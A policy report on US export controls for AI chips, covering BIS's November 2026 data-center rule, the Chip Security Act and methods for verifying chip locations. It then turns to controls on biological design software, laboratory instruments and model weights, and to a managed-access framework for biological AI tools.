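Asking about ownership and purpose is less intrusive than inspecting a customer's data, and banks have asked similar questions for decades. BIS could protect customers better by accepting a report from an independent auditor who has seen the operator's files, so that the seller never receives the customer list. The rule may allow this, since it requires "sufficient information" about the operator's checks.

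Data centers in Southeast Asia will probably lose business from large Chinese customers such as Alibaba. Some operators may be able to rent the same chips to customers elsewhere, and others can apply for a license. Operators that built for Chinese tenants might buy Chinese chips for them instead, a risk that American chip companies also saw in the Diffusion Rule.

The rule could also increase smuggling. A Chinese company that loses its rented Blackwells still wants the computing power, and its obvious options are to buy weaker chips lawfully, rent in the United States or pay a smuggler. BIS was therefore sensible to introduce the license requirement for the five countries at the same time, but smugglers can move to a country not on the list.

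### Whether BIS has the authority

WilmerHale doubts that existing law supports every part of the rule. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS power over the export and transfer of items, but the agency had long held that computing power was a service rather than an item. BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, suggesting that it needed a new law. An operator in Malaysia could argue that it had only changed tenants, without exporting or moving anything.

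BIS can best defend the rule by arguing that it still controls items. Its regulations define a transfer within a country as a change in the end use or end user, so a chip can be "transferred" without leaving its rack. That definition supports requiring companies to get permission for a new forbidden use. It gives weaker support to the claim that companies should have known since 2023 that renting more than half of a data center to a Chinese company required a license, because BIS had not told them so.

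## The Chip Security Act: checking where chips are

The November 2026 rule requires sellers to ask who uses the chips in an overseas data center, but BIS still has no routine way to check whether the chips are in the building named on the paperwork. The Chip Security Act, a bill that Congress may pass before the end of 2026, would require a routine location check for advanced AI chips sent abroad.

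### What the bill requires

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously in March 2026. Its Republican sponsor, Bill Huizenga, offered a revised text in June as an amendment to the House's annual defense bill (Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). Under that text, every advanced AI chip a company exports, or moves between or within foreign countries, must have a "chip security mechanism". The mechanism must make it possible to reliably verify whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a country under a US arms embargo, or to any other country the Secretary of Commerce adds.

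Despite its name, the mechanism does not have to be part of the chip. The Secretary can accept

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site;
- periodic attestations, or signed statements, that all the chips are accounted for;
- location checks in which a chip answers a message from a trusted server, using secure software or firmware (the low-level software stored on a device);
- any other method that can show with "significant confidence" that a chip has not gone to a forbidden country.

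The requirement can differ by region and by company. An American cloud provider might sign statements for its data center in Tokyo, for example, while a new operator in Malaysia has to accept audits and location checks.

An attestation is the cheapest option and depends most on trust. The text limits it to American companies, their subsidiaries and others that the Secretary finds reliable. An American company must also have kept continuous and secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. So a server maker could not attest to machines it had already sold, such as those Supermicro sold in the alleged scheme involving Company-1.

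The requirement leaves gaps because it excludes chips inside the United States and chips that are not designed or marketed for data centers. Smugglers also want some gaming cards. According to *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026), the $300 million of servers in the California case from October allegedly contained Nvidia's RTX 4090 and 5090 gaming cards as well as A100s and H100s.

The Secretary may also keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it. Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal experience, argues in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the record should be compulsory. This criticism is sound because inspectors can't identify a missing chip without knowing which chips should be there.

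### The deadlines

Much of the bill's effect depends on how quickly the Commerce Department acts. The table shows when the deadlines in Huizenga's text would fall if the bill were enacted on December 31, 2026.

| Step | Deadline | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce tells Congress which mechanisms it plans to propose | 210 days after enactment | July 29, 2027 |
| Proposed regulations | 270 days after enactment | September 27, 2027 |
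| Final rule, with mechanisms required | One year after enactment | December 31, 2027 |
| First study of stronger mechanisms | Two years after enactment | December 31, 2028 |
| Last date for requiring the stronger mechanisms | Two years after that study | December 31, 2030 |

These dates are deadlines, so Commerce could act sooner. Rehman points out that the original bill of May 2025 gave the department 180 days to require the first mechanisms, half the time the current version allows.

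The reporting requirement also became weaker between March and June. The committee's version said the final rule would require companies to tell BIS whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip was still in a permitted place. Huizenga's June text says only that the rule "may" do so. Without that requirement, a company could notice that 500 chips had stopped responding and BIS might not find out.

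### Status in the defense bill

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) sets US military policy each year. Congress has passed one every year for the last half century, so lawmakers often attach other bills to it. In July the Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) described a plan to add the Chip Security Act to the Senate's version along with two related bills:

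- The AI OVERWATCH Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months.
- The MATCH Act would have US officials negotiate with allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, and then apply American controls to foreign companies' sales.

*US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that the House had passed its own defense bill without comparable restrictions, so negotiators from the two chambers had to decide whether to keep them. On December 3, Senator Tim Scott, chairman of the Banking Committee, became the last lawmaker to agree among those whose approval was needed. Eastland reports, citing people familiar with the talks, that the three bills had changed very little.

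As of December 4, negotiators had not released the final text of the defense bill, which both chambers still have to pass and the president has to sign. In November, The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the administration had given lawmakers technical advice on the measures but had not endorsed them.

### Who would make the visits

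BIS already visits foreign buyers, but it has few people to do it. Judging by Bloomberg's figures for recent staff losses, it has about 430 employees left to cover every kind of dual-use good. The administration has asked Congress for $450 million for BIS in fiscal year 2027. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a study for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Avellar and Grunewald (2026) conclude that even this would not fully close the gap.

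The Chip Security Act would add few staff. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, expects BIS to need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees at about $240,000 each per year, or $12 million through 2031 (CBO's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026)). They would write regulations, process license applications, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. CBO does not mention new inspectors.

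Companies would therefore have to carry out or pay for most of the checking. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS accredit independent auditors, which it does not do now. Auditors would allow many more visits, but if data centers choose and pay them, lenient auditors will get more business. BIS could reduce that risk by assigning auditors itself and repeating some of their inspections.

### What an inspector has to check

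An inspector compares the serial numbers at a site with a list of the chips that should be there. BIS can build a rough list from license applications and export filings, but these record all past shipments rather than what a site currently holds. BIS rules do not generally require buyers to keep inventory logs, except at data centers it has approved as validated end users.

Checking serial numbers is not enough, because anyone can print a label. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants put labels and serial numbers on replica servers, and that one defendant posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors get the names of the company's representatives in advance, check their credentials on arrival, inspect labels for tampering, and confirm that the equipment works. The most reliable test is to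 switch a chip on and verify its identity using the secret cryptographic key that its manufacturer built into it, which a replica lacks.

### How many chips to check

An inspector does not need to examine all 10,000 chips in a large data center. The random sampling that could measure smuggling worldwide also works inside a single building. If 5% of the chips are missing and the inspector looks for 59 chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one gap is

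1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.95,

or about 95%. The table gives the number of chips needed for the same level of confidence when more or fewer are missing. In the last row, 37% is the share of Megaspeed's imports that nobody has publicly explained.

| Share of chips missing | Chips to check for a 95% chance of finding a gap |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 37% | 7 |

The sample size barely depends on the size of the site. Checking 59 chips is enough whether the data center should hold 5,000 or 100,000, so sampling is most useful at the biggest sites.

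This works only if the inspector draws the sample from the shipping records and then looks for those specific chips. An inspector who instead picks 59 chips from the racks will find all of them present, however many others have gone to China. The sample also has to be spread over the whole site. At eight chips per server, 59 chips would fit in eight neighboring servers, so a smuggler could pass a check of that one area by leaving only those servers in place.

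One missing chip does not prove diversion, because chips also break. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100s and H100s at an American supercomputing center, where staff replaced about 0.45% of them a year. If a data center did not update its records for a year, the chance that a sample of 59 would include at least one replaced chip is

1 − 0.9955⁵⁹ ≈ 0.23.

Nearly a quarter of law-abiding sites would then show a gap. Inspectors should ask for repair records before drawing conclusions. A second sample would usually show whether a few chips had failed or 5% were missing.

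### Why visits must be unannounced

The sampling calculation assumes that the chips at the site on the day of the visit are normally there. An operator that knows the date can bring some back, borrow others or set out replicas. A company with one set of servers and two declared sites could show the same machines at both if the visits were a week apart.

Huizenga's text calls for "periodic" audits, and Rehman objects that this word permits visits on a fixed schedule. BIS could make the visits unannounced, but the definition doesn't require it to. Rehman compares this with nuclear inspections, which include both scheduled and short-notice visits.

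Unannounced visits are harder to arrange. Foreign governments may want notice before American officials enter a private building. The procedure that Avellar and Grunewald describe also starts with the company sending its inventory, a map of its racks and the names of its representatives, so the company would know that a visit was coming. BIS could avoid this by requiring companies to keep those documents on file with the agency all year.

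### Chips sent in by mail

The 2023 CNAS proposal would also surprise operators, by requiring owners to produce randomly chosen chips at short notice. In Avellar and Grunewald's version, the owner would have 24 to 48 hours to ship the chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office, where staff would check and return them. An owner who had sold the chips to a buyer in China would have to get them out of the buyer's servers and back across the border within two days. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method as highly effective and think it would disrupt data centers very little, since data centers already swap out faulty chips.

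Embassies would need secure storage and people trained to recognize a replica or a chip with another chip's serial number. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few high-risk places such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Owners would have to use an established courier whose records would show where the package came from.

### Inspection by video

Inspecting chips by video costs less than sending an auditor to the site. Fixed cameras can monitor the racks continuously, or an auditor can direct an employee who walks through the building with a camera. Nuclear inspectors have used fixed cameras in tamper-resistant housings for years.

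AI can now generate convincing live video, so a smuggler might show an auditor a data center that does not exist. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that the auditor ask the employee to do something unexpected, such as hold up a code or open a particular server. They also suggest giving each camera a cryptographic certificate that identifies it, and placing it in view of another camera that would record anyone interfering with it. They still rate video as only moderately effective.

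They also recall that international nuclear inspectors missed Iraq's secret weapons program in the late 1980s and early 1990s because the inspectors concentrated on facilities they knew about. A chip inspector who visits only declared data centers could make the same mistake. The inspector would notice that a chip was missing from a declared site, but would have no visit scheduled to the place where it had been moved.

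### Measuring distance by signal delay

The method that has attracted the most attention uses the time a message takes to reach a chip and return. It relies on a landmark server, a trusted computer at a known location, and works as follows:

1. The server sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature, which shows that the right chip answered, and records how long the reply took.
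4. The server repeats the test and keeps the fastest reply, because a busy network can slow a signal down but cannot speed it up.

A signal in optical fiber covers about 200 km per millisecond, roughly two-thirds of the speed of light. It has to travel both ways, so

maximum distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2.

A round trip of 5 milliseconds puts the chip within about 500 km of the server. The chip is usually much closer, because cables take detours and computers need time to respond. A radio link can carry a signal at nearly the speed of light, 300 km per millisecond, which would raise the limit to 750 km.

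If the server is in Singapore, a reply from China's island of Hainan, nearly 2,000 km away, would take about 20 milliseconds by fiber and about 13 by radio. A 5-millisecond reply therefore rules out China. A server in Hanoi, less than 150 km from the Chinese border, would need a reply within about 1.4 milliseconds to rule out China on its own. Several servers in different places would narrow down where the chip could be, which is why Avellar and Grunewald recommend a dense network near high-risk countries.

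The verifier learns only how far away a chip could be, not exactly where it is, and the test does not expose the data the chip is processing. GPS would be more precise, but according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, its signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data center and are easy to fake.

Industry has also considered having neighboring machines check on each other. A speaker in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes systems that constantly confirm their neighbors are still nearby, so a smuggler would have to move the whole group. That would catch the theft of a few servers, but not the removal of an entire cluster.

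### How a smuggler could defeat the test

A smuggler can exploit a generous time limit, even though no signal can travel faster than light. Suppose the verifier in Singapore accepts replies that take up to 25 milliseconds, to avoid rejecting lawful chips with slow connections. Any chip within 2,500 km could then pass, including one in Hainan whose owner rents a fast private cable. The limit has to be short enough to exclude chips in China, which may cause some lawful chips to fail.

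Extracting a chip's secret key would be more effective, because a computer in Singapore could then respond in place of a chip in Shenzhen without a telltale delay. An attacker who controlled a landmark server could also falsify the timing. The method's reliability therefore depends on how well the keys and servers are protected.

The most common problem will probably be chips that don't respond. A chip can respond only when it is installed, switched on and connected, so the test cannot follow chips during shipping or storage, or in data centers that keep their machines off the internet for security. A chip that doesn't respond might be broken, in a box, on an isolated network or in China, and somebody would have to visit to find out.

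### Nvidia's own software

Nvidia already has software that can report where its chips are. The company announced the product, now called Fleet Intelligence, in late 2025 as a tool for managing data centers and made it generally available in May 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that the software estimates a chip's position from operating data and network delays.

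Customers install a small open-source program on their servers, and the program collects data and sends it to a service that Nvidia runs. The program cannot switch a chip off, according to Jacobs in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*. Jacobs also thought it unlikely to hinder smugglers, who could decline to install it.

Nvidia has since made Fleet Intelligence harder to decline. In November 2026, Bloomberg reported that cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to enroll if they wanted to become official Nvidia partners. On November 30, Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence at all "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that Nvidia will also inspect sites after delivery, and that it has not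 disclosed any penalties for customers who refuse.

The software covers more than 100,000 chips, fewer than the 136,000 processors that Megaspeed alone imported. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that Nvidia gave no date for the new requirement. It adds that the software runs on three generations of chips but can check cryptographic identity only on the two newest, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Reports about the older H100s and H200s are therefore easier to falsify.

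The program runs on the operator's machines, so the operator can remove it. Nvidia would notice that the reports had stopped, but would have to investigate one of its own customers. For this reason, *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the servers.

### A 5G radio built into the chip package

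A chip's replies over the internet pass through the operator's computer and many networks, which makes their timing irregular. Rajaraman and colleagues, at Texas A&M University, proposed in November 2026 to put a 5G radio and a cryptographic processor in the same sealed package as the AI chip. A licensed phone company would run a private 5G cell at each approved site, and the chip would answer the verifier through that cell instead of the operator's equipment.

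A smuggler can relay the signal undetected over about 100 km of fiber for each millisecond between the fastest normal reply and the slowest one the verifier accepts. In simulations of ordinary 5G, that gap was 39.28 milliseconds, enough for a relay of about 3,900 km. A faster and more regular type of 5G cut the gap to 2.60 milliseconds, or 260 km, and the simulated verifier rejected every reply relayed from 300 km away.

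A chip that passed a check would get a short permit to keep computing. If it failed a later check, it would stop when the permit ran out and restart after its next successful check. The verifier would flag a chip that failed nine or more of its last 1,000 checks. Since a lawful chip fails about one check in 1,000, Rajaraman and colleagues calculate a false alarm rate of about one in a million for each set of 1,000 checks.

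These results come from a simulation with one device on an otherwise empty network. Nobody has built the chip, and the simulation left out some of the proposed features, including the comparison with the phone company's records. The design requires new hardware and can halt a chip remotely. Huizenga's text does not direct Commerce to require either. Even if a manufacturer adopted the design, the millions of chips already sold would need another method.

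### What the studies conclude about cost and value

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the internet-based method would cost under $1 million for firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for landmark servers. At $34,000 a chip, the upper figure is the price of about 370 chips. An earlier IAPS paper, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, estimated that a system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. The estimates have grown as the plans have become more detailed. The estimates also leave out the cost of investigating chips that do not respond, which could easily be larger.

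CSET calls the cost of location verification "feasible but non-trivial". It finds that checking location by signal delay, backed by physical inspections, is more robust than using video or mailed-in chips, and cheaper than inspections as the number of chips grows. But it warns that the methods have significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. It expects the methods to help mainly by giving investigators leads and raising smugglers' costs.

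Both studies support combining signal delay with visits, but they differ somewhat on mailed-in chips. CSET would let companies try different methods before BIS chooses one. It would also make a single body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales. That would go further than the bill, which allows but does not require Commerce to keep a record.

### The industry's objections

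Eastland reports that Nvidia and other companies in an industry group had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. The objection about feasibility is now weak. Dorsey (2026), writing for the Heritage Foundation in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, notes that researchers have demonstrated the delay method on H100s, and Nvidia is selling the idea as a feature of its software. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which lobbies for the bill, says Nvidia agrees that it can verify location with software. But nobody has tested the method at full scale against a smuggler who is trying to beat it.

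Supporters can cite CBO, which expects the bill's mandate on private companies to cost less than $214 million a year, the legal threshold for a major mandate. But CBO did not count conditions on export licenses as mandates, so its estimate covers only the cost of the information that companies without a license would have to give BIS. It does not include what chipmakers and data centers would spend on tracking.

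Companies also worry that foreign customers will avoid chips that report to Washington, or that hackers will exploit the new features. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* raised the security concern about the 2025 version of the bill. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* replies that the bill explicitly forbids backdoors, kill switches and spyware.

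That reply overstates the protection. Huizenga's text provides that nothing in it directs the Secretary to require a kill switch, or anything else that would hinder a chip or seriously weaken its security, but it does not forbid the Secretary from requiring these things under other legal powers. A buyer in Malaysia or the Gulf might reasonably want a firmer promise.

The bill takes into account that American companies could lose sales. Commerce must assess foreign competitors every year. It can waive the requirements if they place an undue burden on American companies and other conditions hold, but it must first send Congress a quantitative justification. The bill also asks Commerce to consider looser export rules for chips that have the mechanisms, which would give buyers a reason to prefer them.

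Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argued in 2025 that a tracking system does not match how companies build, deploy and move chips. This is a fair criticism of plans that depend on signals alone, since a chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor, a reseller and a warehouse before anyone switches it on. The current bill partly addresses the problem by allowing audits and inventories, but BIS lacks the inspectors to carry them out.

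## Export controls on biological software, equipment and models

Methods for tracking AI chips rely on each chip being in only one place, but biological design tools are files that anyone who has them can copy. US export controls have mostly reached these tools indirectly, through the software that runs DNA synthesizers and the instruments that produce data for training AI. In 2025 BIS also tried to control the weights of the largest AI models directly, but never enforced that control and removed it in November 2026.

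### The Australia Group and DNA synthesizers

The Australia Group is a forum in which 42 countries and the European Union agree on common export controls for chemicals, biological agents and equipment that could serve a weapons program. It first met after Iraq used chemical weapons in 1984, which uncoordinated export controls had helped make possible, according to The Strategist's *As AI worsens WMD threat, Australia must lead response*. Members agree on shared lists, but each government makes its own licensing decisions. Unlike the International Narcotics Control Board, which does both for narcotics, the group does not set quotas or add up what its members ship.

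The Australia Group's *Control List of Dual-Use Biological Equipment and Related Technology and Software* (2025) consists almost entirely of hardware, such as large fermenters and high-containment laboratories. It covers automated DNA synthesizers, which build DNA from a sequence in a computer file, if they are designed to make continuous strands longer than 500 DNA letters.

In November 2020 BIS proposed to control the software for these machines as well. It argued in the Federal Register that someone with the software and a suitable synthesizer could make pathogens and toxins without obtaining any controlled organism or genetic material. The group agreed in May 2021 to add the software to its list, and the US rule took effect that October. It requires a license for software that is both

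- designed for a synthesizer on the control list;
- capable of designing and building functional genetic elements, such as working genes, from digital sequence data.

The rule also covers know-how for developing such software, which could include proprietary algorithms or design specifications, according to Mondaq's *Department of Commerce Expands Export Controls Related to Certain Life Sciences Software*.

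A protein design tool such as RFdiffusion does not meet the first condition, because its developers did not design it for a synthesizer. It produces a design, and the user can then order the DNA from a supplier. The control might apply to a similar tool if a company built it into its synthesizer's software.

One commenter objected to the words "capable of" because an exporter might not know that a program could do something its makers never intended. BIS replied that a control limited to software designed for making pathogens and toxins would be far too narrow. This is reasonable because the first condition already excludes most general-purpose software. BIS expected only 15 additional license applications, partly because exports to other members of the group generally do not need a license.

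### Instruments that produce data for AI

In January 2025 BIS began to control two kinds of laboratory instrument, partly because their data could help train biological design tools. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Controls on Certain Laboratory Equipment and Related Technology* (2025) covers

- flow cytometers and cell sorters with at least 26 detectors or channels, or specially designed for spectral analysis. A flow cytometer measures cells one at a time as they pass through a beam of light, and more detectors let it record more about each cell;
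- liquid chromatography mass spectrometers specially designed for "top-down" proteomics, which analyzes whole proteins without first cutting them into pieces.

These instruments produce data in the quantity and quality that AI developers need. WilmerHale's *BIS Increases Export Controls on Key Biotech Equipment* (2025) quotes BIS calling them "highly suitable for generating large, detailed biological datasets". BIS worried that some countries would use the data to train AI for military purposes, such as improving soldiers' performance, connecting brains to machines and developing new materials. BIS added biological weapons only as a possibility, so the rule has at least as much to do with military competition as with preventing a pandemic.

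Exporters do not need a license to send the instruments to a group of mostly allied countries, and an existing exception lets them ship to most other countries without applying. They need a license for countries under a US arms embargo and a few others, including Pakistan. BIS presumes it will deny applications for China, Macau, Russia, Iran and North Korea, among others. The rule excludes instruments that the Food and Drug Administration has authorized as medical devices, so many hospitals should avoid the paperwork.

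BIS also required exporters to file a record whenever they ship one of these instruments to a country on its lists of security and proliferation concerns, even if the shipment does not need a license. Officials could use these records to compare the number of instruments shipped with the number in a laboratory, as they could for chips. BIS expected about 1,170 more licenses a year.

The data is much harder to track. The rule controls the machines and the know-how for making them, but not the measurements they produce. A company in Shanghai could send samples to a laboratory in Singapore that lawfully owns a controlled cytometer and get the results by email. Renting chips abroad created a similar gap in the chip controls until November 2026.

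### The control on model weights

Besides setting chip allowances, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required a license to export the weights of any AI model trained with at least 10²⁶ computational operations, unless the developer had published them. Companies based in allied countries could store such weights in most places without a license if they met security conditions. For most other recipients, BIS would deny a license by default. It also claimed authority over models that foreign companies had trained on chips subject to US rules.

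The Bureau of Industry and Security used computing power as a stand-in for a model's abilities. It set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations because controlling smaller models would have achieved little, since developers already stored them around the world and foreign companies offered similar ones. It expected models above the threshold to make dangerous activities significantly easier, including developing biological weapons.

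This threshold left out most biological design tools because they need far less computing power. RoseTTAFold trained for four weeks on eight chips. If those had been H100s running constantly at peak speed, the total would have been

8 chips × 989 × 10¹² operations per second × 2,419,200 seconds ≈ 1.9 × 10²² operations.

That is about one 5,000th of the threshold, and the true figure is lower because the chips were an older, slower type. A developer would need about 42,000 H100s running at peak speed to reach 10²⁶ operations in four weeks. In a biosecurity hackathon report, Durrani (2026) similarly warned that specialized models needing little computing power might escape the control even if they were useful for designing new pathogens.

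President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a lower threshold for biological models, requiring developers to report those trained mainly on biological sequence data using more than 10²³ operations. RoseTTAFold would have been below that threshold too. The order did not restrict exports, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

The rule also excluded models with published weights, whatever their size. BIS reasoned that open weights let independent researchers study safety and small companies build products, and it knew of no open model that had reached 10²⁶ operations. Developers could also train an open model further without a license, using up to 2 × 10²⁵ operations or 25% of the operations in the original training, whichever was higher. The minimum allowance was about a thousand times the RoseTTAFold figure above, more than enough to adapt an open model to biology.

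Excluding published model weights made sense for enforcement. BIS warned that if a model's weights were diverted even once, it would be difficult to stop them from spreading. A developer who publishes weights cannot recall them, so a license requirement could affect only the decision to publish. BIS judged that the benefits of publication outweighed the risks "for now".

Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* explains that BIS's May 2025 decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule also applied to the rule's control on model weights. Holland & Knight report that the November 2026 rule on overseas data centers formally removed that control and its extension to foreign models.

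### Why a quota does not work for software

The Diffusion Rule set chip quotas for most countries, but for good reasons it set no quotas on copies of models.

When a company diverts 1,000 chips, its stock falls by 1,000, so a count can reveal the loss. But if an employee copies a model's weights and sends them abroad, the company still has the model, so the stock accounting that raised doubts about Megaspeed would show no gap.

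Officials cannot count copies of biological design tools. A developer can record how many times people download a file from its website, but one laboratory may download it many times or share it with many others. Nobody declares the later copies to customs, and they have no serial numbers.

Export law mostly does not cover published software. The Australia Group's controls exempt software that is available without restrictions on further distribution or sold freely to the public, and US rules treat published software similarly. A developer can therefore remove a tool from these controls by posting it online.

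No one can state how many copies of a biological design tool lawful users need. The need for morphine grows with the number of patients, but a laboratory that doubles its research can keep using the same copy of a design tool. Officials could allow one copy per laboratory, but someone intent on misuse would also need only one. A quota can limit the harm from diverted chips because that harm grows with the number diverted.

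Some commercial software vendors limit the number of users by selling a fixed number of "seats" and making the program contact a license server before it runs. This works only if the vendor keeps the program closed and users cannot remove the check. Requiring such a check for a biological model would be a step toward keeping the model on the developer's own servers.

Licenses are still possible for closed design tools. The company selling the tool can name its customer, and officials can decide whether that customer should have it, which is how the 2021 rule works.

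### What officials could count instead

Officials could still count some of the things people need to build or use a biological design tool. The table shows who would have the records and what a count would miss.

| What officials could count | Who has the records | What a count would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory instruments | Exporters and customs agencies | What users make or measure with them |
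| Use of a hosted model | The developer | Use of downloaded tools |
| Training data | Laboratories and databases | Public data and later copies |
| Computing time | Data center operators | Small models |

Laboratory instruments are the best candidates for a quota because they are physical, expensive and fairly few, and a laboratory can justify how many it needs by the number of samples it handles. The United States added automated peptide synthesizers, which make short protein chains, to its controlled instruments in December 2024, when it adopted the Australia Group's control on them (Export Compliance Daily, *BIS Adopts New Chembio Controls, Finalizes Automated Peptide Synthesizers Rule*, 2024).

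Buyers can still avoid controls by splitting their orders. The Australia Group controls fermenters of 20 liters or more, so someone could buy several smaller ones without a license. For this reason, the group's list recommends alerting manufacturers to "aggregate orders" of small fermenters. Counting equipment also reveals little about how it is used. An inspector who finds a DNA synthesizer in the right room still does not know which sequences it has made.

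National authorities are considering ways to make these records more reliable. According to SIPRI (2025), a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict, they are interested in using distributed ledgers, shared databases that are hard to alter unnoticed, to verify trade flows and the authenticity of documents. Such a ledger might expose a forged export license for a mass spectrometer, but it would not help when someone emails a model without any paperwork.

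Hosted use of a biological design tool is easy to count because the developer's servers handle every request. If a laboratory needs 10,000 protein designs a month and officials set a limit of 11,000, a staff member who wanted 50 designs for a harmful purpose could get them from the surplus. A limit of exactly 10,000 would not help much, since the same person could take 50 from the laboratory's normal use. The number of designs does not show whether any of them is dangerous. The developer's records of who asked for what are more useful, and they are the basis of managed access.

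US export controls have largely not restricted hosted use. The November 2026 rule targets customers who rent large amounts of computing power, but using a biological design tool requires very little.

**Training data** can be measured, but it is as easy to copy as software, and much of it is already public. AlphaFold2, for example, was trained largely on the Protein Data Bank, an open archive of protein structures. Restrictions could still work for new measurements that few laboratories can make, provided that their owners never publish them. The protection would then come from secrecy, and counting the data would add little.

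**Computing time** is the easiest to compare with the chip controls. RoseTTAFold's training used

8 chips × 28 days × 24 hours = 5,376 chip-hours.

A Chinese company renting 758 H100s, just under the threshold in the November 2026 rule, could use that many chip-hours in about seven hours, on faster chips. A limit low enough to catch such a project would also require operators to report a huge number of ordinary ones. Computing limits are more useful for the few developers who train very large biological models.

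### Proposals for biological AI models in 2025 and 2026

The November 2026 rule removed the general US control on model weights without adding one for biological models. The Australia Group has not announced one either. Its October 2025 equipment list has one software entry, for DNA synthesizers. At their June meeting, members updated their control lists and discussed AI, noting "both its benefits and risks", but the chair's statement does not mention a control on AI models (Australia Group, 2026).

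Britain and the European Union both take part in the group, and members can add their own national controls. The *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* (2026), another hackathon report, compared 14 American and four British policy instruments with AI models for protein engineering. It found that the rules in both countries are fragmented and mostly cover what happens after a model has produced its output. It was a quick survey, not an exhaustive legal review, but its finding fits the American controls on synthesizers.

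Older export rules may still apply to what a model tells its users. The Australia Group's list covers technical information directly associated with controlled pathogens and toxins, unless it is public or part of basic research. According to an article in Lawfare, American companies could break US export law by testing whether their models can help someone build a biological weapon, even if they do all the testing in the United States. One likely reason is the "deemed export" rule, which treats sharing controlled technology with a foreign citizen in the United States as an export to that person's home country. A company could therefore need a license before letting a foreign member of its safety team see a model's answers, while anyone abroad can download an open protein design tool without one.

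## Managed access to biological AI tools: checking who the user is

Managed access to a hosted biological design tool relies on knowing who the user is, because counting requests does not identify dangerous designs. The developer provides the tool through a controlled service and vets users more thoroughly if the tool is riskier.

Biologists already accept some identity checks. Anyone who wants influenza genomes from GISAID, a shared database, must register with an institutional email address and agree to its terms. In early 2026, two proposals extended the idea to AI tools.

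### The Nuclear Threat Initiative's four risk levels

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) sorts tools into four levels of risk and matches each level to a set of checks on users. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, published it in January. Carter and Butchello based it on a workshop and on interviews with developers, funders and biosecurity experts.

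What a user can do with a model depends on which parts the developer hands over. A user with the code and weights can run the model, train it further, remove its safeguards and pass it on, all without the developer's knowledge. A user with the code and training data can rebuild the model, given enough computing power. If the developer offers only an application programming interface (API), through which users send requests to its servers, it keeps control of the model and can monitor requests and refuse some of them.

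| Risk level | Example of a tool | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | General model trained on many kinds of protein or genome sequences, with no laboratory validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of a virus that is commonly used to deliver gene therapy | Legitimate users with a reason to need the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
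| 4, high | Trained on genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new laboratory data | Legitimate users with a specific project that requires the tool | Legitimate users with a reason to need the tool |

Above level 1, a user who accesses a tool through an API has to pass only the checks required for a full model one level lower. A developer can therefore reach more people by hosting a risky tool than by distributing copies of it.

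A developer chooses a level by comparing its tool with a list of misuse scenarios for eight categories of biological AI. Three features can then raise the level: new experimental data, the ability to produce designs unlike anything in nature, and usefulness across many organisms. Laboratory evidence counts for a lot, so the general model is at level 2 and the gene therapy tool at level 3. The general model covers far more of biology, but nobody has shown that the general model's designs work.

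Someone who downloads the full level 2 model could train it further on their own laboratory data, which might turn it into a level 3 or 4 tool without the developer finding out. A developer that allows further training only through an API can at least monitor it.

Developers also rate the risk of their own tools. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that many developers lack the expertise for a full risk assessment, and recommend that they work with biosecurity specialists. A developer that wants many users has a reason to choose a low rating, much as Nvidia and AMD had a reason to describe the risk of diversion as low in every application to sell chips to China. A journal or funder could ask for a second opinion on the rating before publication.

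### What counts as a legitimate user

The checks build on each other:

- **Identifiable, legitimate users** confirm an email address or phone number and show a link to an institution or group with a proper interest in biological AI. An institutional email address would often be enough.
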